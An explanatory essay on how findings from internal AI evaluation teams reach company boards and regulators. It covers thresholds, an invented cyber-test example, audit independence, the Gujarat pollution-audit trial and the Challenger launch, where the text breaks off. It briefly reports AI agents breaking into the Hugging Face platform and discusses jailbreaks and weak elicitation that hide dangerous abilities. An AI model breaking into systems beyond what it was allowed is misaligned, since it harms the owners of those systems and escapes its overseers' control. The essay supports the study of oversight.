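# Whether internal AI evaluation teams can report unwelcome findings to boards and regulators

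## How a test result travels from evaluators to directors and officials

Companies that train the most capable AI models have internal evaluation teams that test the models for dangerous abilities, misbehaviour and weak safeguards. These teams are often the first to learn that a model can, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended computer network. Some findings are unwelcome because acting on them would lose the company money, delay its work or damage its reputation. Directors and public officials could act on such findings, but they don't run the tests and know only what others tell them. Their ability to act therefore depends largely on whether evaluation teams can report findings to them in full and without punishment.

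The question became pressing in 2026. In August OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, slowed the release of its model Astra because, after internal evaluations, it could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber-attack ability (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). In September it held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over concerns from its own researchers (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). In November Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, disclosed that Anthropic had postponed some launches because its safeguards against misuse were too weak (Entrepreneur, *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*).

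### What evaluation teams test and what companies publish

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an association of AI developers, divides assessment into two stages. In a capability assessment, the team tests whether a model reaches a threshold, a level of ability the company has linked to severe harm. If the model reaches it, the company adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. A mitigation assessment then checks how well the safeguards work and whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead.

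Capability tests are difficult because they reveal only what the tester manages to draw out of the model. A tester who gives the model poor tools or clumsy instructions can wrongly conclude that it is harmless. Results also become outdated after release, as outsiders keep finding new jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and new ways to prompt the model. For that reason, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, conclude that tests of the model itself need to be repeated often.

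The thresholds come from a safety framework, the company's published rules on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyber-attacks, and AI's ability to speed up AI research, and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. For cyber-attacks, a model counts as High if, among other things, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development as well. A model that crosses a threshold can therefore still be released if it meets the conditions. On 1 September Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to release Astra, with limits, even though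 the model met the Critical threshold.

Companies also change their frameworks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its own in August 2026. In the breach, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

A company usually publishes a system card, a report on its tests and their results, with each major model. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, which serves a similar purpose, OpenAI reported that the model resists jailbreaks much better than its predecessor, citing offline tests and attempts by staff and outsiders to break the safeguards. Companies write these documents, choose their contents, and tend to publish them on launch day, when readers can no longer influence the decision to launch.

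### Directors and authorities

A board of directors is a small group that oversees a company, usually on behalf of its owners. Directors appoint and can dismiss the chief executive, and they approve the largest decisions, but they do not run the business day to day. They typically meet a few times a year, work from papers that management prepares, and leave detailed subjects to committees.

Some companies give the board a second source of information through internal audit, a team that checks how management handles risk and reports to the board directly. Gomez and colleagues argue that AI developers should consider having one. They also point to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires each signatory to assess its own handling of severe risks and report the results to its board or an equivalent body. That helps, but an assessment of the process can leave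 out any particular test result.

Several public authorities might receive a finding, and their powers differ. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose models. California's Office of Emergency Services takes reports of serious safety incidents under a state law on frontier developers, the companies that use the most computing power to train their models. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute can test a model and give advice, but cannot block a release. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered the suspension of Anthropic's model Fable 5 within days of its public release. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a review of nine AI companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, describes the episode.

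### An invented example

The following example is invented, and the company in it does not exist.

The company is about to launch a new model. Under its safety framework, a model crosses the cyber-attack threshold if it can break into a well-defended network from start to finish without human help. The company has promised not to release such a model without stronger safeguards, which would take several weeks to build. In the first round of tests, the new model failed all ten attempts. Nine days before the launch, the evaluation team improves its method by giving the model better software tools and a place to keep notes, so that it does not lose track of a long attack. The model now succeeds in three of ten attempts.

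Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If the attempts are independent, 3 successes in 10 give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%, and a manager could fairly call that thin evidence. But the threshold concerns what the model can do, and one genuine success shows that it can. An attacker can also try again. At a success rate of 30%, ten tries give a 97% chance of at least one break-in, and even at 7% the chance is about one half. The ten failures in the first round are weaker evidence than they look, even leaving aside the poorer tools used in that round, because a model that succeeds once in ten tries on average will still fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time.

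A stronger objection is that the practice network may have had no defenders watching it, whereas a real attacker who fails several times may get caught. The Frontier Model Forum lists other faults that a second group can find by repeating a test or reviewing its design: errors in the set-up, biased scoring, results that change greatly with small changes in the wording of a prompt, and hacking exercises that measure skill at puzzles more than skill at real attacks. The threshold in the example also gives no success rate, so people can disagree over whether 3 in 10 crosses it. The High and Critical cyber thresholds in OpenAI's framework give none either. These objections are reasons to check the result and state its limits, but poor reasons to leave it out. An honest account would include both rounds, the change of method and the doubts.

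### Six steps from the test to a decision

For the 3-in-10 result to make any difference, six things have to happen.

1. The company lets the team look. Here the team had the time, the computing power and the permission to try a better method after the first round had already given a convenient answer. Any of these can be missing. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, which leaves little room for second tries, and a manager can close testing on the day a model first passes. The team may also have access only to an earlier version of the model than the one customers will get. Some limit is reasonable, since a team could go on improving a test for ever. The trouble starts when the answer so far decides when testing ends.

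2. The team writes down what it found. Evaluators might record only the first round, label the second "exploratory", or pool the two and report 3 successes in 20. They might also repeat the test until a lower number turns up and keep that one. Nobody has to order this. An evaluator who knows the launch date, and who knows which colleagues have worked towards it for a year, may soften the record unasked.

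3. Management passes it on. The result goes first to the team's own manager and then to more senior ones, and each has a reason to wait. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a field where American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Investors do not always punish caution: Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day he announced a delay of that length to the training of its next model, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He presented that delay as a precaution, however, with no specific incident or concern behind it, so the rise offers little comfort to a manager who is holding a bad result. Such a manager can sit on the finding for nine days, or shorten it to "cyber testing complete, some follow-up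 under way", which would be true.

4. The directors receive it. If the next board meeting falls after the launch, they learn of the result too late to use it. If it reaches them in time but deep inside a long paper, they may not notice it, and a director without technical training may not see why three successes matter more than seven failures. Someone from the team could explain this in a few minutes, provided that the people who set the agenda let that person into the room.

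5. The company tells an authority. Possibly no legal duty covers the result, since the model is still unreleased and has harmed nobody. Where a duty might apply, the company's lawyers can read it narrowly, or send a report from which they have removed the telling passages. If the company stays silent, an employee could approach the authority alone, and fear of dismissal may prevent that. The authority then needs staff who understand what they are reading.

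6. Someone acts. The company could postpone the launch, restrict the model to trusted customers or switch off some of its abilities, and an authority with the necessary power could order it to do so. Everyone may know of the result and still do nothing, because each person thinks the decision belongs to somebody else, or because the company's promise turns out to have exceptions. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached agreed danger levels.

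The order can vary. A company may inform an authority before its board, and a whistleblower, a person who reports danger or wrongdoing at work, can bypass management. Failures at the start are the hardest to detect. An auditor or a court can still discover a written finding that a manager suppressed, but if the team never runs the second round of tests, there is no finding to discover, and everyone further along can say in good faith that the model passed.

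### Reporting, advising and stopping

Discussions of safety teams often confuse the powers to report, to advise and to stop a launch. Someone with the power to report can put a finding before a person who can act on it. Someone with the power to advise can recommend what to do about it, but the people in charge may refuse. If someone has the power to stop a launch, it cannot go ahead until they agree or the model meets a set condition. In the invented example, a team that can only report sends the directors both rounds of results. A team that can also advise recommends a delay of several weeks. If the team can stop the release, the launch does not happen on the ninth day.

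OpenAI's framework separates these roles fairly clearly. Test results go to a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff, which can recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protection, as OpenAI explained when it updated the framework. The company's leaders then accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. For Astra, OpenAI also introduced what it calls a "blocking" evaluation, which could stop the model before staff used it internally. The evaluation tests alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

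People disagree about whether an evaluation team or advisory group should be able to overrule executives. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. The argument for this is that leaders who can refuse advice can hear a clear warning and launch anyway. The argument against it is that evaluators know a model's risks better than its uses, which may include helping defenders find and repair the same flaws. A veto also makes every test more consequential. If 3 successes in 10 would automatically halt a launch, everyone who wants the launch has a reason to dispute the scoring or prevent the second round.

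Amodei has proposed putting part of this power into law. His plan, as WPXI reported it, includes "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" when safety and security have not improved to match. He also wants government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, to test models themselves, which would make officials less dependent on what a company chooses to tell them. Without such tests, officials could not use a legal power to stop a release until someone inside the company reported that the model had reached the threshold.

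## What it means for a company's own evaluators to be independent

Evaluators are independent to the extent that no pressure changes what they look for, conclude or report. One way to test this is to imagine that a bad result would not harm the company. If the evaluation team would still have run the same tests, drawn the same conclusion and sent the same report, it acted independently. If it would have tested for another week or written a blunter summary, something other than the evidence influenced its work.

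An evaluation team can change a finding in response to a sound argument without losing independence. In the example of the invented company, the model broke into a practice network in three of ten attempts. If a product manager shows that one of the three successes was a scoring error, the team should lower its count to two. The team does lose some independence if it accepts a weak objection because the manager decides its bonuses, or if it checks only the successes for scoring errors.

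It also matters who the team is independent from. A team can be independent of the product managers but still report to a chief executive who wants to launch the product as much as they do.

### The parts of independence

The team's scope covers which dangers it tests for, how many attempts it makes and when it stops. If the manager responsible for the launch sets that scope, the second round of tests in the invented example may never happen.

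Evaluators' independence also depends on who controls their pay, promotions, budget and jobs. That person can influence them without making threats, because evaluators can foresee how causing a long delay would look at their next pay review. If they own shares in the company, they face a further pressure that no manager controls, and it would remain even if they reported to someone else.

Evaluators' independence depends partly on access to models and computing power, which is easy to overlook. A team cannot repeat a long hacking test without many hours of computing time, and it learns little about the finished model from an early version. Refusing this access rarely looks like interference, because the company can say that the machines are busy or the final version isn't ready.

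Independence also depends on who controls the report. Managers have good reasons to read a draft, such as correcting facts or removing details that would help an attacker. But a manager who is also allowed to rewrite the conclusions, withhold the report or choose its readers can undo careful work at the last moment.

Strength in one part of independence does not make up for weakness in another. If someone else chooses a test because the model will pass it, a team with complete control over the wording of its report can still truthfully write that the model passed.

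### Honesty, competence, authority and being external

Independence depends on the situation in which an evaluator works, so even an honest evaluator can be thoroughly dependent. Independence also doesn't guarantee competence. A university laboratory with no stake in the launch may miss a dangerous ability because it does not know how to draw it out of the model. Independence is also different from authority, which is the power to make something happen. A team that can only report may be fully independent, while an executive with a veto and a large shareholding has considerable authority but little independence.

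External evaluators are not necessarily independent, although people most often confuse independence with being external. An outside firm that needs the company's next contract may depend on it heavily. Outsiders can also fail to keep their distance in less obvious ways. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) cites FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI built to test models. OpenAI secretly had access to the questions and many of the answers. Manheim and his colleagues think internal auditing "easily becomes safety-washing", but they consider external audits trustworthy only where credible standards exist.

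### The three lines model

Many large companies, especially banks, divide responsibility for risk according to the three lines model. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes the first line as the one that provides the company's products and is ultimately responsible for managing their risks. The second line provides expertise on risk, and monitors and challenges the first. The third line is internal audit, which takes no part in core operations. In a bank, the first line makes loans, the second sets lending limits and checks that they are followed, and the third checks whether the whole arrangement works. The head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust the risk estimates it gets from the chief risk officer.

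AI evaluation teams sit in the first or second line. Schuett notes that the people who build a model often also test it during training, which is first-line work. They have strong reasons to release the model quickly and may play down a worrying result, "consciously or not". In the second line, a separate team may test the model again before release, using prompts the developers have not seen. Neither is internal audit in the strict sense, although people often use the term for any test a company runs on itself. An internal auditor would ask whether the evaluation team had enough time, whether its tests measured the right thing and whether anyone had pressured the team over its conclusions.

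The second line's role is inherently difficult because it has to both help and challenge the first line. An evaluation team that helps design a filter against dangerous requests and then tests it is partly assessing its own work. The third line avoids that problem but can still come under pressure. Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors, regardless of the formal reporting structure.

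### The sceptical argument

A sceptic about internal evaluation can argue as follows.

1. Evaluators' pay, shares and careers depend on the company.
2. An unwelcome finding costs the company money, time or reputation.
3. People who depend on someone tend to judge in that party's favour, even when they are honest and try to be fair.
4. Outsiders therefore cannot take a clean report from an internal team at face value.

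The first premise is true of almost any employee, but the degree varies. An evaluator with scarce skills and several job offers can afford to annoy a manager. One whose savings consist largely of company shares has more to lose. Suppose that an evaluator holds shares worth $2 million and expects a delay to lower their price by 3%. A bad finding then costs that person $60,000. (The figures are invented, and investors may react quite differently.)

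Making evaluators declare their shares may not help much. Daylian Cain, Don Moore and George Loewenstein found that disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire, according to the abstract of their article, reproduced in Decision Science News. Advisers who have declared an interest may feel morally freer to give biased advice.

The second premise has exceptions. Crossing a threshold may be only a minor setback if the company expected the result and has already built the safeguards. The setback is larger when the safeguards are missing or inadequate and the company's own rules call for a pause. Schuett thinks the people involved then have strong incentives to conclude that the safeguards are good enough.

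Defenders of internal evaluation can reply that a company also loses from a disaster it failed to foresee, so it has a selfish reason to test properly, hear bad news early and reward the people who bring it. Schuett illustrates the cost of haste with Alphabet, Google's parent company, which lost $100 billion in market value when its share price fell 9% after the chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

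How far this reply holds depends on the size and likelihood of the losses. Suppose the delay that the evaluator expects to cost 3% would prevent a disaster that would halve the share price. A shareholder who cared only about money would prefer the delay if the chance of disaster were above 6%, because a 6% chance of losing half the shares' value is an expected loss of 3%. At a 2% chance, the same shareholder would prefer to launch, although a 2% chance of a major cyber-attack or an epidemic could be far too high for the public. Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, and much of the harm would fall on other people.

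Timing also weakens the reply. A missed launch date hurts the responsible manager this quarter, while a disaster may come years later, when the manager has moved on, and investigators may never trace it to the model. Bard's errors were public and immediate, so they hurt Google at once. The reply therefore works well for common faults that customers notice quickly, but much less well for the rare and severe dangers that evaluation teams exist to find.

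### Experiments on bias in judgement

Researchers have tested the third premise, which is a claim about psychology. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) describe "moral seduction", in which professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, ran three experiments. The first involved 139 auditors at one of the four largest American accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer and decided whether to approve the company's accounts. The researchers told half of the auditors to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half to imagine that an outside investor had. Auditors who imagined working for the company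 approved 29% of the accounts on average, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor (p = 0.037). The auditors also gave their own figures for the disputed items, but the difference between the two groups' figures was not statistically significant.

Eight percentage points is a modest gap, but the auditors were under very little pressure, since there was no client and nobody's income was at stake. They also had reasons to be on their guard. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice.

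The second experiment used 112 paid volunteers in groups of four: a buyer and a seller of a fictional company, each with an adviser. After advising their clients, the advisers gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value. They earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of a panel of professors' figure, which was $14 million, and nothing for favoring their clients. Sellers' advisers still gave an average of $17.6 million and buyers' advisers $9.8 million. The advisers knew they were biased but badly underestimated by how much. When the researchers asked how far their role had shifted their estimates, sellers' advisers said about $0.9 million and buyers' advisers about $0.1 million.

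Some advisers received a flat fee, some shared in their client's gain, and some could hope for further business from the client. These differences had no significant effect on the private estimates, but 56 advisers across six conditions are too few to rule out a moderate effect of pay.

In the third experiment, every adviser received the same flat fee. The researchers varied how well adviser and client knew each other, from no contact to a few minutes of friendly conversation. Sellers' advisers again gave higher private estimates than buyers' advisers ($16.5 million versus $11.3 million), and closeness made no significant difference. More than half of the advisers bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only a quarter of the estimates were.

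The premise holds up in these tests, but they may not fully apply to internal evaluators. The volunteers argued for one side before judging, while an internal evaluator does not usually have to argue for the product. The comparison is closest when an evaluator has helped build a safeguard, or has publicly defended the company's safety record, and must then judge whether a new model is safe.

### The Gujarat trial

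The best evidence on the effects of changing an evaluator's incentives comes from factory audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit yearly audits of their emissions to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, the regulator recertified auditors every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to audit. Still, plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that should have cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

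Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try something different. Their sample held 473 plants, of which a random half (233) entered a new scheme for two years while the other 240 kept the old rules. The new scheme had these features:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
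- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

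Towards the end, the researchers sent the colleges to back-check a sample of plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors. For particles in the air, those plants' auditors had reported 7% of readings as above the legal limit, but 59% of the back-checks were above it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were just under the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), where they would attract little attention, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

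The new scheme cut such false reports by about 80%, but 39% of auditors' readings for airborne particles still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

Audit firms behaved differently when different people chose, paid and checked them. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants in the new scheme, so the scheme had not simply attracted better auditors. The plants in the new scheme responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest sites.

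The trial can't show which feature caused the results, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution in the new scheme jumped at the start of the second year, just when the bonus for accuracy began, which hints that the bonus mattered, but the researchers did not randomise that change. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the features support one another. Without back-checks, a better-paid auditor could keep the extra money and still accept a bribe. Even with back-checks, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable if plants could choose their auditors. And if the fee were too low, randomly assigned auditors could not afford to measure anything.

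Rechecking only some of an auditor's readings can deter falsification quite strongly. If each reading has an independent 20% chance of being rechecked, the chance that an auditor who falsifies ten readings avoids every recheck is only about 11%.

The regulator adopted only part of the reform, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). 3ie is a non-profit that helped to fund the trial. The regulator's leaders approved the changes in 2012, and random assignment and fixed fees began in January 2015, after the state's High Court agreed. The on-site back-checks had still not begun in 2019. A former official said the regulator had adopted only the suggestions it found practical. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, studied the model but changed nothing.

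CAG's *Other important issues*, a 2022 chapter from India's Comptroller and Auditor General, examines 26 of the audit reports from 2017 to 2019. Only six assessed how much pollution the plant released into the air, and five of those got the calculation wrong. Auditors' data also did not match the regulator's inspections, and the public could not see the reports. These findings show that free choice of auditor was only one of the system's weaknesses, but without a comparison group they cannot show that the reform failed. The regulator had also never asked auditors for some of the missing figures.

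### From hired auditors to employees

Rewards for accuracy left people biased in the laboratory experiments, but in the Gujarat trial a package that included such rewards removed most of the false reporting. The size of the reward may explain part of the difference, since $3 is not much, but the kind of error probably matters more. An auditor who invents a reading knows it is invented and can decide to stop. The advisers had to judge an uncertain value and did not know how wrong they were.

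AI evaluation involves both measurement and judgement. Counting how many of ten attempts succeeded is measurement, like reading a pollution meter. Deciding whether three successes cross a threshold that doesn't specify a success rate takes judgement, more like valuing a company. Checks and better incentives should protect the count well, but the judgement less well.

Employees also differ from hired auditors in ways that could make them either less or more independent. An audit team in Gujarat could serve up to 15 plants a year, so a busy one could survive losing a client, whereas an employee who loses a job loses a whole salary. But an employee's salary does not usually depend on one report, and a company cannot easily find a more lenient evaluation team nine days before a launch. Many evaluators also chose the work because they worry about the dangers of AI, while auditors who sold cheap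 pollution reports were not typically motivated by concern about pollution.

Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Griffin and Tang of one credit rating agency, a firm that investors rely on to judge how risky a loan or bond is. The agency's internal surveillance team judged certain complex bundles of debt more accurately than its ratings team, which was closer to the business, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Differences in skill or information might also explain this, but the finding suggests that employees' positions within a company can affect their judgment even if the company pays them all.

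An AI company could imitate each feature of the Gujarat scheme, with some difficulty.

| Feature in Gujarat | Closest equivalent for an internal team | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of auditor | Someone outside the product's management picks who tests each model | The company may have only one team with the skills |
| Flat fee from a central fund | Pay and budget fixed in advance, beyond the control of launch managers | Shares still tie evaluators to the company |
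| Back-checks | A second group repeats a random share of the tests | The group needs the same model version, tools and computing power |
| Pay for accuracy | Rewards for results that hold up when others repeat the test | A danger that both groups miss may never come to light |

The back-checks, the feature that Gujarat's regulator failed to keep, may be the most useful to copy, because a second group can repeat a hacking test without having to persuade anyone to reorganise the company.

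### What a clean report is worth

If the premises hold, a clean internal report still counts for something. Suppose that one in five new models has a certain dangerous ability. The internal team detects the ability in 80% of the models that have it, reports it clearly in 60% of those cases, and never raises a false alarm. All of these figures are invented. A dangerous model then has a 48% chance of an unwelcome report (0.8 × 0.6) and a 52% chance of a clean one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model with a clean report is dangerous is

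(0.2 × 0.52) / (0.2 × 0.52 + 0.8) ≈ 11.5%.

The report lowers the estimated risk from 20% to 11.5%. A reader who assumed that the team reports everything it finds would put it at a little under 5%. The sceptic is right that such a reader trusts the report too much, but ignoring the report would also be a mistake. An unwelcome report from the same team deserves more trust than usual, because the team wrote it against its own interest.

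### The case for keeping evaluators close

Separation has drawbacks that could outweigh the gain, as the same arithmetic shows. A distant team might report 95% of the dangerous models it finds, but find only 40% of them because it knows the models less well. An unwelcome report would then reach readers for 38% of dangerous models, compared with 48% for the inside team. The distant team would have to find slightly more than half of the dangerous models to do better. If the company used both teams, and their misses were unrelated, the figure would rise to about 68%. In practice, two teams that use the same tools will tend to miss the same things, so the real gain would be smaller.

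Evaluators who are kept apart from a model's development risk losing knowledge they need to test it. Gomez and colleagues write that direct tests of a model require scarce specialists and close integration with the training process. People who watched the model train know which abilities improved suddenly and which instructions produce its best work. An evaluator who arrives at the end with a standard test may see the model fail ten times and conclude too soon that it lacks the ability being tested.

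Distance also makes it harder for evaluators to get access. The most informative material, such as the model's code and logs, is also what a company most fears losing. Gomez and colleagues find that using an in-house team exposes less of this material to outsiders but raises greater doubts about independence. Access also depends on trust. Schuett observes that some AI developers already seem to have a divide between product and safety staff, and an engineer who regards evaluators as inspectors may volunteer less about a model's odd behaviour.

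Influence over design is perhaps the greatest loss when evaluators are separated from developers. An evaluator who works alongside the developers can warn them months before launch that a planned feature will make hacking easier, when changing it is still simple. A separate team may give the same warning in a more impartial report nine days before launch, when acting on it is difficult and everyone has a reason to resist.

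Evaluators can keep much of this knowledge if the company separates control over them from the product's management but lets them keep working beside the developers. In the laboratory, advisers' judgement shifted according to which side they worked for, while a friendly chat with the client made no detectable difference. The comparison deserves caution, because a few minutes of conversation is a poor substitute for years of shared work, but it suggests first considering whom evaluators answer to. Someone outside the product's management can set their pay and protect the wording of their conclusions with almost no loss of technical knowledge. Control over scope and access is harder to separate, because evaluators need the developers' advice on what to test and their help in running the model.

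The remaining conflict is between shaping a safeguard and judging it. A company with enough evaluators can give the two jobs to different people, who can talk to each other freely. A small team may have nobody to spare, in which case the company would need to bring in an embedded evaluator, a member of an outside organisation who works alongside its staff.

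## How unwelcome findings are weakened before they are reported

A finding can fail to reach a company's directors even when nobody forbids reporting it. Evaluators may run too few tests to notice a danger, describe it so mildly that nobody reacts, or mention it only in conversation. They often have decent reasons for these choices. Directors can then receive an accurate report and still not learn that the model is dangerous.

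### Before there is a finding

The scope of the tests limits what a team can find. The invented company's threshold, for example, covers only attacks that the model carries out without human help. Suppose the model nearly completed an attack but needed a person to correct one command. A team that tests strictly for the threshold would record the attempt as a failure, although many criminals could make that correction themselves. "The model did not cross the threshold" would be accurate, but a director could easily take it to mean that the model is safe.

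A deadline that leaves enough time to establish reassuring results may be too short for alarming ones. If a model fails a test for a dangerous capability, as everyone hoped, the team can move on, but if it succeeds, the team has to read the logs, look for scoring errors, repeat the attempt and answer sceptical colleagues. Hurried teams are also likely to keep the automated tests, which can run overnight, and drop those that need outside experts or weeks of trial and error.

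A dangerous model can also look harmless if elicitation, the work of drawing out its abilities, is weak. For instance, a team may record that a model can't write an attack program when it has only been trained to refuse, and a jailbreak would get past the refusal. To learn what an attacker could do with the model, the team would need a version that doesn't refuse. Making and testing that version takes staff time and computing power, and the result may be a finding that nobody wants.

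### Between the test and the report

Wording tends to soften in small steps. In the invented company, an evaluator might log that a model "broke into the network in 3 of 10 attempts". The team might summarise this as "sometimes succeeded with improved tools", the manager might note "some ability under favourable conditions", and the directors might then read "limited cyber capability" in the board paper. Each version is a defensible summary of the one before it, yet the last would also fit a model that never broke into anything. Because the team's summary left out the number, the directors can't ask whether three in ten is a lot.

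Lawyers can influence how a finding is worded and who reads it. In the United States, attorney–client privilege generally lets a company withhold, even from a court, confidential communications in which it seeks or receives legal advice. The privilege protects the communication but not the underlying facts, so a company can't make a test result secret by copying a lawyer into an email. The result can still become harder to find if lawyers commission the study, because they may decide who reads the drafts, and staff may hesitate to pass anything on for fear of losing the protection. Companies need to be able to ask their lawyers frankly whether a result creates a legal duty. But directors can normally read privileged material, so privilege is a poor reason to keep a finding from them.

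Advice not to write things down can also have an innocent reason, since a half-formed worry in a chat message can look like a confession in a lawsuit years later. But people drop the numbers from a spoken warning as they repeat it, and nobody can check it against the logs. If a manager forgets the warning, the evaluator cannot show that they gave it.

Many companies review their staff's research before publication to protect trade secrets, personal data and details that could help an attacker. Outside evaluators can face similar reviews and redactions. Reviewers can influence a paper even if they don't edit it, because authors who know which topics cause trouble can avoid them.

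### Suppression, summary and disagreement

A person suppresses a finding by deliberately keeping it from a reader they know would want it. An ordinary summary leaves out only what would not change the reader's decision. In a scientific disagreement, the critic thinks the finding is wrong, or weaker than its author claims. Any of these can produce the same bland paragraph in a board paper, and people rarely write down their motives.

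Some signs help to tell them apart. A short summary is less worrying if the directors can easily get the full report and speak to its authors. A fair critic also questions good news. A manager who checks the scoring of the three successes should also want to know why the other seven attempts failed. If the authors and the critic cannot settle their dispute, an honest report describes it.

The direction of the edits matters as well. Suppose a reviewer makes eight changes of tone and all eight make the model sound safer. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the chance of that would be 1 in 256. The pattern is a reason to ask questions, but it does not prove bad faith, since the evaluators may have a habit of exaggerating.

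### What silence means to a director

When findings are lost, both silence and a clean report become less reassuring. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that tests catch 90 of those 100 and never raise a false alarm.

1. Of the 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe.
2. The tests catch 90 of the dangerous models and miss 10.
3. If the team reports every detection, the directors hear nothing about 910 models: the 900 safe ones and the 10 that the tests missed. The chance that one of these models is dangerous is 10/910, or about 1.1%.
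4. If only half of the detections reach the directors, they hear about 45 models and nothing about the other 955. Of those, 55 are dangerous: the 10 missed and the 45 unreported. The chance of danger is now 55/955, or about 5.8%.

In general, if *p* is the chance of danger before testing, *d* the share of dangerous models that the tests catch and *r* the share of detections that reach the directors, the chance of danger after silence is

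*p*(1 − *dr*) / (1 − *pdr*).

A director who hears nothing cannot tell from that alone whether the tests are weak or reports are being lost, because *d* and *r* appear only as a product. With these numbers, better reporting would help much more than better tests. Perfect tests, with half of the detections still reported, would lower the chance of danger after silence only from 5.8% to 5.3%. Reporting every detection from the existing tests would lower it to 1.1%.

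A company can lose about half of its findings without anyone covering them up. If a finding has to pass through three people, and each passes it on clearly 80% of the time, only about 51% of findings arrive intact (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

Real tests raise false alarms, so managers have good reason to question bad results. Suppose the tests also flag 10% of the 900 safe models among the 1,000. There would then be 90 true alarms and 90 false ones, and a manager would be right to ask for a second look at every alarm. The directors have a problem if the second look never happens, or if it happens after the launch.

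### The night before the Challenger launch

Investigators have documented in unusual detail how one warning weakened as it passed up through management. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch because hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. All seven people on board died. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) took testimony from the people who had argued about the launch the night before.

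Morton Thiokol built the space shuttle's boosters in Utah for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of each booster. Since 1982 NASA had classed them as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after hot gas had damaged O-rings on an earlier flight, Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's manager for the boosters, placed a formal constraint on further launches. He then waived it for six flights in a row.

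NASA's launch reviews went up through four levels. Contractors certified their own parts at Level IV, and project managers such as Mulloy reviewed them at Level III. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, was at Level II, and Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters, was at Level I. Neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about the constraint or the waivers. The readiness papers for the flight were several inches thick but did not mention the O-ring problem. The booster project did not class O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the system that tracked anomalies from one flight to the next.

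On 27 January forecasters predicted about 26°F (−3°C) for the next morning's launch. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and Thiokol's engineers were alarmed. In a first call at 5:45 p.m., Judson Lovingood, Marshall's deputy shuttle project manager, thought Thiokol was recommending a delay and advised his boss, Stanley Reinartz, to alert Aldrich. Reinartz thought Thiokol was only raising questions that needed an answer, and decided not to tell Aldrich.

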